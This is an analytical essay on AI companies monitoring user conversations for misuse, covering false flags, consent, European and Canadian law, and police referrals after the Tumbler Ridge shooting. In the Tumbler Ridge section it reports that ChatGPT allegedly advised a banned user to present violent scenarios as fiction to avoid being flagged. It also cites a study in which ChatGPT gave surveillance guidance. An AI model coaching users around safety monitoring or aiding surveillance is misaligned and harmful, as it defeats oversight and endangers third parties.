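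Insider abuse is a feared but undocumented harm at the AI companies, though it has happened elsewhere. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted private information about its critics. Anthropic's controls on staff access would make such abuse harder but would not rule it out. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) describes risks from assistants that connect a person's messages, calendar and files. A company could infer things from the combination that no single app would reveal, and it might also collect the data as "threat intelligence" and share it in ways users can't see. These concerns are reasonable because agents already need such access, but the article presents them as possible harms, not ones that have occurred.

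### When the company flags the wrong person

If a classifier wrongly blocks a question or sends it to a weaker model, the user loses some time. If a reviewer reads a wrongly flagged conversation and clears it, a stranger has read it, though the user may never know. Anthropic may also keep flagged chats for up to two years, so an innocent person's conversation could be obtained by a court or stolen for longer than if it had not been flagged.

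Companies call bans "enforcement", a term that understates the damage they can do. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's infected groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse and the company closed his account, as Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2022. He lost his email, contacts, phone service and years of family photographs. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. An assistant account usually holds less than that, but people will lose more in a ban as they move their work and personal records into assistants.

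Anthropic and OpenAI both let banned users appeal, and each company decides the appeals against its own bans. In Anthropic's published half-yearly totals, only a few per cent of appeals have succeeded. Perhaps the bans are accurate, since many hit spammers and automated accounts. Or perhaps the reviewers look too briefly, or users can't argue well against a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The EU's GDPR gives people a right to human review of decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them, but it isn't clear that losing a chatbot account is significant enough to qualify.

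Monitoring is likely to wrongly flag toxicologists, journalists who cover terrorism and lawyers who defend people accused of it, as well as security consultants and virologists. Novelists and abuse victims who want to know how stalking software works may also look suspicious. Professionals may be able to get wider access by proving who they are, but a frightened person asking about her husband's spyware has no such credentials.

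The risk of being wrongly flagged can also depend on a user's language and nationality. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. This was public content on a social network, so the bias may not carry over to assistants. AI companies could show whether it does by publishing how often they reverse flags in each language, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have done so.

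Chilling effects may be spread more evenly across people than false flags are. In the Swiss experiment, women and older people were generally less comfortable sharing opinions or searching for sensitive topics, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that reading about data collection affected them more than other participants.

### Harm to people who never notice

Defenders of monitoring can reply that most users never notice it, and the evidence on chilling effects supports them. PRISM had been running since 2007, but the readers Penney studied changed their habits only when newspapers reported it. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) reports that most respondents did not know that most services train on their chats by default. Presumably even fewer know about misuse classifiers.

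Users who don't know they are monitored take fewer precautions. They confide more, so a court order or a breach exposes more about them. If a company tells users plainly what it stores, they face less of this danger but are more likely to censor themselves. Saying little has the opposite effect, though a company can't count on users remaining unaware, because lawsuits and leaks make the news. The only way to reduce both harms is to store less, or to store data where the company can't read it.

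Some customers did notice in 2026. Microsoft and the ARC Prize Foundation adopted restrictions that are clearer examples of changed behaviour than anything yet published about individual assistant users. They aren't typical chilling effects, though, because both organisations had confidential material to protect and said openly what they were doing.

Defenders also point out that misuse invades people's privacy, often on a far larger scale than monitoring does. This is true of the theft of North African identity records and of the Malian telephone surveillance system. Ordinary users can get help with surveillance too. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested 55 plain requests for help with potentially harmful surveillance, and ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of them.

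Anthropic acted too late to prevent the theft or the Malian system. If monitoring had prevented either, it might have protected more people than it wrongly flagged. Hussain's result points to refusal as a different remedy, because a model that refuses to help spy on someone protects that person immediately, whether or not the company keeps the conversation.

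## Can users consent to being monitored?

People who open a ChatGPT or Claude account accept terms that allow the company to check their conversations for misuse. If accepting the terms counts as valid consent, users have agreed to bear the burdens of monitoring and have little ground to complain about them. Consent has this power in surgery, where a surgeon who operates without it commits an assault. In *Murky Consent*, the privacy-law scholar Daniel Solove (2023) uses Heidi Hurd's term for this power, "moral magic", but he thinks that most consent in privacy law is a fiction.

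Research ethics has the best-developed test of valid consent. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American rules on human research, requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 also required that they be free to stop taking part. Consent given by clicking on a website need not meet the standard of a drug trial, but these four conditions help to show where it falls short.

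### What users know

Both companies disclose monitoring in their terms and help pages, but few people read such documents. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23.7% of 211 British chatbot users surveyed had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) reports that few of the 267 American users surveyed knew much about these policies.

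Failing to read an agreement doesn't make it void. A tenant who signs a lease without reading it still owes the rent, though a court may refuse to enforce a clause that no tenant would expect. So it matters whether human review would surprise users. When Malki and colleagues described a company's staff reading someone's chat history, 91.0% of participants thought it possible, but only 39.8% had heard of it. In DuckDuckGo's survey, a third of active AI users knew none of six facts about chats, one of which was that employees can review them.

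Companies could correct much of users' misunderstanding about monitoring with one sentence in the chat window. IAPP reports that every provider in the comparison it describes lets human reviewers read consumer chats in some circumstances, but only Google's Gemini warns users prominently. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes a Reddit user who noticed the warning in Bard, as Gemini was then called, and cited it when advising others not to type anything private.

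Telling users about monitoring may matter to them almost as much as asking for their consent. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an outside body received their conversations. Participants rated how appropriate this was on a 100-point scale. Ratings were about 4 points lower when users were not told than when they were asked for consent in advance. When users were told but not asked, the difference from asking was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the average rating was only 37.6, so many participants disliked the sharing even with consent. None of the scenarios involved a provider checking its own service for misuse.

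### Understanding, refusing and leaving

A user can know that staff may read flagged chats and still not understand what she has agreed to. The pharmacist who asks about poisonings would need some idea of how often harmless questions like hers are flagged, and neither company publishes that rate. Some people also misunderstand their controls. In the British survey, 36% thought that opting out of training would remove what the model had already learned from their chats.

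Solove (2013) argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that more reading would not solve the problem. He calls the usual legal approach "privacy self-management", because it gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use of their data. They would have to do this for hundreds of organisations, and much of the harm comes from combining facts that seemed harmless separately. The pharmacist, for example, could not have weighed the risk of asking about poisons, because she didn't yet know that she would later mention quarrelling with her husband.

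Whether users agree voluntarily depends on what they could do instead. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume ridiculed the claim that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Assistant users have better options than Hume's passenger, since they can do without an assistant or run an open-weight model on their own computer. But switching from one leading assistant to another won't free them from human review, because all the providers allow it. Some users have given up. One person interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), which studied people who use chatbots for mental health support, said, "I can't stop it anyway." Continued use doesn't prove that such people don't mind. Public Citizen's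 *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox* summarises Solove's argument that failing to manage one's privacy can be rational, because the task is endless.

Large firms had more power to refuse than consumers did. When Anthropic made storage compulsory for its strongest models, some firms restricted their use of them, and Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers on the replacement. Consumers received a pop-up window, and Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to accept new terms. After that, they had to choose a training setting to continue using Claude. They had a real choice about training but no comparable choice about safety monitoring. Firms have duties to their own clients, which partly justifies the special treatment. But a patient describing her symptoms may have as much to lose as a bank, and Anthropic would not redesign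 its system because one patient left.

Users can withdraw consent only by leaving the service, because an opt-out from monitoring would benefit attackers most. Even after a user leaves, the company may keep her flagged chats, and she can't check that it has deleted the rest. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) said they would be much more confident that data had been deleted if a watchdog confirmed it than if the company did.

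For consumers, then, accepting the terms is weak consent. In *Murky Consent*, Solove argues that weak consent should authorise only a little, and that the company should also have duties to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. He doesn't want regulators to decide for everyone, because that would deny people even the limited choice they have now. On this view, clicking "accept" might permit a brief automated check for attack planning, but it would not permit the company to use the same conversations for whatever it later finds useful.

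### Agreeing to a search for unknown dangers

The discussion so far assumes that the company can tell users what it is looking for, which is true only of dangers it has already identified, such as data extortion or help with a biological weapon. The company also monitors users to find dangers that nobody has thought of, and it cannot describe these in advance. A company that knows less about its model therefore has a stronger case for monitoring users, but it can tell them less about what they are consenting to.

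A company that doesn't know what dangers its model poses still controls the monitoring, so it can tell users how long it stores their text, who may read it and what may happen to them as a result. Air passengers don't know every threat that security staff have in mind, but they know roughly what the search involves and when it will end. Users could agree to monitoring with similar limits.

Storage makes those limits harder to keep. Suppose the company learns in the third week of the month that a certain kind of question about antidotes often precedes a poisoning. It writes a new classifier and runs it on everything it has stored, including what the pharmacist asked in the first week. Nobody considered her question suspicious when she asked it, so the company could not have warned her in any notice.

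Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Biobanks store blood samples and health records for studies that nobody has designed yet, so they can't describe those studies to participants. Many use broad consent, in which people agree to a general kind of research under continuing oversight. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 with broad consent to health-related research. Participants agree to a system for deciding how their samples and data are used, and they rely on it to reject uses they would object to.

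From 1990, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, understanding that it was for work on diabetes. The consent form used broader wording, and researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The research on origins conflicted with the tribe's own account of its history. In 2010, the university settled the resulting lawsuits by paying $700,000 and returning the remaining samples.

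The table shows what an AI company would have to do to meet the conditions of broad consent.

| Condition in a biobank | Equivalent for an AI company | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research stays within a stated field | Software searches only for a published list of grave harms | Companies also use monitoring to enforce their other rules |
| A committee independent of the researchers oversees new uses | An outside body approves each new danger before software searches stored chats for it | Companies decide for themselves |
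| Participants hear what researchers have done | Users receive notice of new searches, with totals for flags, reviews and mistakes | Companies publish selected cases and some totals for bans and appeals |
| Participants can stop further use of their data | Leaving the service also ends storage, apart from open investigations | Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years |

Meeting these conditions would make it much more reasonable to agree to an unspecified search, but it would not make the agreement voluntary. Users who decline an assistant's terms lose the assistant, while people lose nothing by declining to join a biobank. Biobank participants, like patients in a drug safety database, are also not suspects. Critics of broad consent add that oversight justifies the research more than consent does, since participants hardly know what they have agreed to. If they are right, a company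 should provide that oversight whether or not its users' consent is valid.

### People who never accepted the terms

Users often mention other people in their conversations with AI assistants. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas et al., 2026) cites a ban on ChatGPT in Australian hospitals after staff who were writing clinical reports entered patients' details without the patients' consent. Outside such confidential relationships, people rarely need permission to talk about others. The pharmacist may tell a friend about her quarrel with her husband, and few would say that she wrongs him. But her friend, unlike a system that monitors users, doesn't store what she says in a searchable record.

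Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions a "Non-User Privacy Policy", but the husband has no reason to look for it unless he already suspects that he appears in somebody's chats. Asking for his consent would be worse than not asking, because the company would have to work out who he is and reveal that his wife had been discussing him. A company can protect people like him only by limiting what it stores and who reads it.

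Employees use assistants under terms that their employer has accepted. European data protection authorities generally doubt that workers can consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because they might lose their job if they refuse. Workers may also know little about what happens to the text they enter. Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work and found that they knew little overall about how it handles data, though those in organisations with a policy on such tools knew more. They collected the data when ChatGPT's enterprise plan was five months old, so workers may know more now.

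Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system under which Anthropic's business customers keep the stored records themselves, could make monitoring worse for some employees. Willing reports that the customer chooses who reviews flagged activity. This is better for a bank with confidential data than having an outsider read it, but an employee who asked the assistant about depression or joining a union might prefer a reviewer at Anthropic to a colleague who reports to her manager.

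Anthropic requires users of its consumer service to be at least 18. OpenAI allows users from age 13, with a parent's permission if they are under 18. Some children will give a false age, and the company may discover this only by analysing how they use the service, so some monitoring has to come before any valid consent. A parent's permission is also an awkward basis for monitoring. Parents may consent to medical treatment for a child because it is meant to benefit the child. Monitoring for signs of abuse or self-harm can meet that test, but monitoring for misuse mainly protects other people. At the least, a reviewer who realises that a user is a child should be slower to treat curiosity about dark subjects as a threat.

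### Can monitoring be justified without consent?

Governments and banks often examine people's affairs without asking, so weak consent doesn't settle whether monitoring is wrong. Political philosophers have developed several justifications for imposing burdens on people without their consent.

One argument for monitoring relies on fair play rather than consent. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who benefit from others' compliance with the rules of a joint enterprise owe the same compliance in return. Users benefit from powerful assistants that companies might not release without monitoring, so perhaps each should accept a share of the burden. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people can't create a debt by giving someone benefits he never requested. He argued that a man who has enjoyed listening to his neighbours' public address system doesn't have to take a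 turn running it. This objection is weaker in the case of AI companies, because their users have asked for the service. But a company selling a product isn't much like a joint enterprise. Its customers already give it money or data, and they have no say in the rules. Some customers, such as businesses temporarily exempt from data storage, also receive the benefits without the same burden.

A hypothetical agreement is one that people would accept if they chose fairly. If you had to choose the rules without knowing whether you would be an ordinary user, a virologist whose work keeps triggering flags, or the victim of an attack, you might well accept a short period of storage to prevent an epidemic, but probably not to catch people who break minor rules. This is a useful way to consider everyone's interests. But as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out in the 1970s, a hypothetical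 contract is not a contract and can't bind anyone. It only draws attention to reasons, which must be good ones in their own right. A company can also easily imagine people agreeing to rules that real people might reject. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, participants rated sharing their chats to fight terrorism no more favourably than sharing them to improve AI products.

The remaining justification is the protection of third parties. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's freedom to prevent harm to others. A would-be attacker's consent is irrelevant because he has no right to veto measures that might stop him. But most monitored users are not attackers. Mill's principle clearly permits a company to stop someone planning extortion, but less clearly permits it to examine millions of people to find him. We accept some mass checks, such as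 baggage searches and random breath tests for drivers, where the check is brief, the harm it prevents is serious and the method is known to work.

Protecting others is the most convincing of these justifications, because it doesn't require pretending that users have agreed to be monitored. It also requires more proof than a user's click on "agree", because the company has to show that monitoring protects other people and that a less intrusive method would not. On the public evidence, real-time blocking comes closer to meeting that standard than compulsory storage does.

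### Legal bases in Europe and Canada

European law makes a similar distinction. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, and two of these are the most relevant to monitoring users.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Compulsory safety monitoring would struggle to meet this standard because users can't refuse or withdraw without losing the service. The alternative legal basis is legitimate interests, which doesn't require the user's agreement. The organisation must have a lawful and genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests or rights of the people affected must not outweigh it, especially if they are children. The regulation names fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest. A person can object, and the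 organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite legitimate interests in their European privacy policies as a legal basis for processing data to prevent misuse. So in Europe the companies mainly claim that safety monitoring is justified whether or not users have consented, and a regulator or court can disagree.

Assistants raise a further problem because people tell them about their health, religion, politics and sex lives. Under the GDPR, legitimate interests alone are not enough to process such data. A company also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules for sensitive data cover the whole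 set. A store of conversations looks very much like such a set, and it isn't obvious which exception would cover scanning all of it for misuse.

Canadian regulators have examined in detail whether users consented to the use of their chats, though for training models rather than for safety monitoring. On 6 May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published a joint investigation into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI argued that users had given implied consent to the use of their conversations for training. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan offices found that the company should have obtained express consent, because the conversations could include sensitive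 information and users would not reasonably have expected this use when the models were launched. Many users were probably unaware that human trainers might review what they wrote.

Quebec's authority applied a different law and reached a more mixed result. It found that OpenAI had properly informed people with an account or the mobile app, but not those who used the free web version. It also found that the default settings should have kept chats out of training.

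All four authorities nevertheless accepted that using chats to improve the models served a legitimate need and that the benefits were proportionate to the remaining risk to privacy. So a practice can be proportionate and still lack the consent the law requires. For safety monitoring, the reasoning about expectations could either support or weaken a claim of consent. People may be more likely to expect a company to look for crime on its service than to train on their chats, but the surveys suggest that many don't expect a person to read them. Canadian federal law also allows an organisation to collect information without consent to investigate a breach of an agreement or of the law, if asking for consent would compromise the information. That exception fits the investigation of a flagged account much better than the storage of everyone's conversations in case one turns out to matter.

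## When should a company tell the police what it has seen?

A company that investigates a flagged account may conclude that the user is planning to hurt someone. It can close the account, which stops that assistant from helping but doesn't alert anyone else to the danger. It can also report the user to the police, which may prevent an attack or may send officers to the home of someone who was writing a story. OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025, and its decision has dominated the debate since.

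### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but made no referral. The company's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

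OpenAI's staff had disagreed about whether to tell the police. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, recounts that the messages described scenarios involving gun violence and that some employees urged the company to alert Canadian police. In a lawsuit, British Columbia makes the stronger allegation that the reviewers who examined the chats found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leadership declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Other plaintiffs allege that staff who handled public and political relations influenced the decision. Dnews' *OpenAI*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called these claims false.

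On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Once her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and it gave that account to the police. *Mother Jones* later reported that OpenAI had closed the first account over a discussion of attacking a famous shopping mall, and that ChatGPT had advised her, on the second account, to present violent scenarios as fiction so that she would not be flagged again. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* summarises both claims.

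British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has said that OpenAI had a chance to prevent the shooting. He may be right. A referral in June 2025 could have led the police to a troubled teenager and the weapons in her home, although if the report about the mall is right, it would not have told them about a plan to attack the school eight months later. How much the police would have done is unknown, and Canadian authorities are still examining her access to weapons and the mental health support she received.

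The ban may also have made matters worse in one way. It alerted the user that someone had noticed her without alerting anyone who could help or restrain her, and OpenAI lost track of her when she opened the second account.

### How OpenAI's threshold changed

OpenAI had described its practice publicly in August 2025, two months after the ban. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reported that reviewers could contact the police if they judged that a user posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

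In a letter sent 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for police referrals "several months ago" with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. This suggests that OpenAI began to change its rule before the shooting, although the public learned of it only afterwards. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its software.

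OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Reviewers refer a small share of flagged cases for more detailed investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company acknowledges that its software can miss a user's intent.

OpenAI's rule still requires the threat to be imminent, but a reviewer no longer has to find a target, a weapon and a date. A reviewer can look for those details in the text, and a colleague can check them. Without them, the reviewer has to judge what kind of person wrote the messages. The looser rule will probably lead the company to report more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, along with more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI has not published an estimate of either number.

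Companies can also take less drastic steps than calling the police. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if a user seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this kept happening. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. A parent can lock up a gun without starting a criminal case, but a parent may also be in danger, and many teenagers won't have linked accounts.

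### The lawsuits and the privacy order

In early September 2026, witnesses to the shooting, including teachers and students, announced 30 lawsuits against OpenAI, adding to seven from victims' families already before a federal court in California (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September. The province and the local school district accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They allege that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thinking, and they want changes to the product and money for a new school. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, which Eby called "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

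OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits by victims and families. It also argues that the suits belong in Canada, because the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who could give evidence are there (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). British Columbia replied in November that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026).

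OpenAI has defended its silence partly by citing the user's privacy. The province responds that the company's privacy policy at the time let it give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. The policy allowed a referral but did not require one, so the decision was up to OpenAI.

In a separate inquiry, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its practices and its applications' interactions with the attacker, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the information. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The commissioner is examining whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its answers, including whether those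 answers could influence behaviour, so the inquiry is more about ChatGPT's answers to the attacker than about why OpenAI did not alert the police.

OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs sealed in the California cases. It relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that limits when certain providers may disclose their customers' messages. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, and ordered most of the material unsealed on 8 December 2026, with weapon-making instructions and some names removed. The ruling leaves open whether the act could ever cover an assistant, but users would be unwise to assume that it protects their chats. Even where the act applies, it allows a provider to alert the authorities in an emergency when someone is in danger of death or serious injury, so it need not have prevented a referral to the police.

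### Why monitoring leads to reporting

In common-law countries, a person who overhears a threat in a bar usually has no legal duty to report it, though most people would think it wrong to ignore a convincing one. The moral duty depends on what the person knows and how easily they could help. Monitoring gives a company the knowledge, and calling the police takes little effort. A company that monitors for safety therefore takes on responsibilities that a telephone company largely avoids because it does not listen to calls.

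The company also has an incentive to report too much. If OpenAI stays silent about a user who later kills someone, it may face dozens of lawsuits. If it reports a harmless user, that person suffers most of the harm and may never learn who made the report. A company that mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore report people on weaker evidence than it would if it weighed both mistakes fairly.

Giansante believes, by contrast, that companies that set their own thresholds and face no penalty for mistakes will tend to do nothing. This is less plausible after Tumbler Ridge than it was in 2025, when a referral risked bad publicity about spying on customers and silence seemed to carry no risk. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image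 classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

Penalising companies only for failing to report can encourage them to report too much. American banks can be fined for failing to report suspicious transactions, but the law protects them from lawsuits by customers they report. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Many investigators complain that reports filed defensively, to avoid penalties, make the useful ones harder to find.

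A company that is liable only for threats it has seen has a reason not to scan or store conversations. American law on child sexual abuse material has this weakness, because a provider must report such material once it knows of it but doesn't have to search for it.

### What a therapist knows

Psychotherapists have faced a similar problem for half a century. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

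In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they conclude, or should conclude by the standards of their profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. This may mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The victim in the case was killed even though the psychologist had told the police, yet people often cite the case in support of telling the police.

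California later narrowed the duty. In 1980 its Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to a threat against no one in particular, and a 1985 law limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A discussion of attacking a shopping mall might not qualify. The Supreme Court of Canada took a somewhat different approach in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case about a psychiatrist hired by a defence lawyer to examine a client. It allowed disclosure when an identifiable person or group faces a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury. The court considered a threat imminent if it created a sense of urgency, even if the attack might be some time away.

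That is a better test for companies than one that requires an attack to be expected within days. An attacker may take months to act, as the one in Tumbler Ridge did, and police who learn of a vague threat early may still be able to take away the person's weapon. But if the test gives less weight to how soon an attack might come, the threat has to be clearer and more serious.

A therapist is also much better placed to apply any such test. She knows who the patient is, something of his history and how he talks about other people. If he says something alarming, she can ask whether he means it, whether he has a gun and whether he has hurt anyone before. She can see him again the next day, change his treatment or arrange for him to go to hospital.

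A reviewer at an AI company usually has only an account and its text. The account may carry a false name, and several people may use it. The reviewer can't hear from someone's voice that they are joking, and a threat may be part of a novel or a role-play that began in an earlier chat. A therapist's patients have come for help, whereas an AI company searches everyone who uses its product, so most flags for rare dangers are false. The company may hold months of exact messages, including things the user would never tell a therapist, but the extra text doesn't help much if the reviewer can't ask the user about it.

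Therapists still predict violence poorly, and a duty to report may discourage the people who most need help from seeking it. A judge in *Tarasoff* dissented partly for this reason. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that had adopted such duties at different times and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. One such study can't settle the matter, because states differ in many other ways. But if the effect is real, it could be larger for AI assistants, since some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they can't face telling a person.

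The court in *Tarasoff* based a therapist's duty to protect others on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI does not treat its users, but its chatbot does respond to them. If British Columbia can prove that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker, OpenAI will seem more like a therapist who gave dangerous advice than a bystander who overheard a threat. Its duty would then come from what its product did, even if it had monitored nobody.

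### The published referrals

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred very few of them, roughly one in a million at most. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the public can't tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not break the total down by country or type of threat, or give the number of arrests and charges. Without those details, the public can't tell how many referrals concerned harmless people.

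OpenAI claims its referrals are helping disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports about two cases as support. In one, the company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Brazilian police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order not to approach the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

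In a clearer case, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *USA Today*, the records again left out ChatGPT's side of the conversation. An officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning. The woman independently described months of calls and messages, and had kept screenshots of his threats. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August 2026 and received eight years' probation.

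The Florida referral looks justified because it involved an identifiable victim, an explicit threat with a date, and evidence from outside the chat. It would have met OpenAI's old threshold as well as the new, looser one, so it doesn't show whether the change was wise. The Brazilian case shows how much a referral can harm a person before any court has decided whether he did anything wrong. In both cases, the police needed ChatGPT's replies, because a violent message may look different if the assistant had just invited the user to continue a story or had encouraged him.

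Anthropic has published less about referrals for violence. In the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes two referrals within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa criticises the company for publishing no threshold for either. If the post is right, Anthropic also had a conflict of interest in judging an alleged threat to its own leader.

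### Should the law require referrals?

Eby has called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and considers it unacceptable for companies to decide alone. Giansante makes the fullest case for a legal duty to report. She notes that banks must report suspected money laundering and that health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. She argues that no institution should set its own standard when public safety is at stake. Her post on the website of CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, gives her own opinion and not necessarily the clinic's.

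Her strongest point is that a democratic legislature, which is accountable to voters, has a better claim than OpenAI to decide how much risk to the public justifies exposing a private conversation. Her comparisons help less in deciding where to set the threshold. Banks report transactions, which are easier to define than violent intent, and *Smith v. Jones* permitted a psychiatrist to speak but did not require him to.

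A legal duty to report comes closer to working for AI companies when it covers child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, hundreds of times the company's rate of referrals for violence. But possessing the material is a crime, so reviewers generally have to judge what an image shows rather than predict what its owner will do next. A law that made violent language equally reportable would lead companies to report many novelists, historians and angry people.

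Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lower thresholds for reporting users to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argues that mandatory reporting would encourage companies to watch users more closely and could expose people to police investigations over private conversations. The same logic would extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. He would require companies to disclose their standards in full and publish yearly totals of what they pass to the authorities. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

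Geist thought OpenAI should be judged on its process and on whether it followed that process. In early 2026 outsiders had little means of judging either, as his own demand for transparency implies. The allegation that leaders overruled the reviewers came out through litigation. OpenAI has promised safety reports every six months from early 2027, but these may not give outsiders enough information, because the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or error rates.

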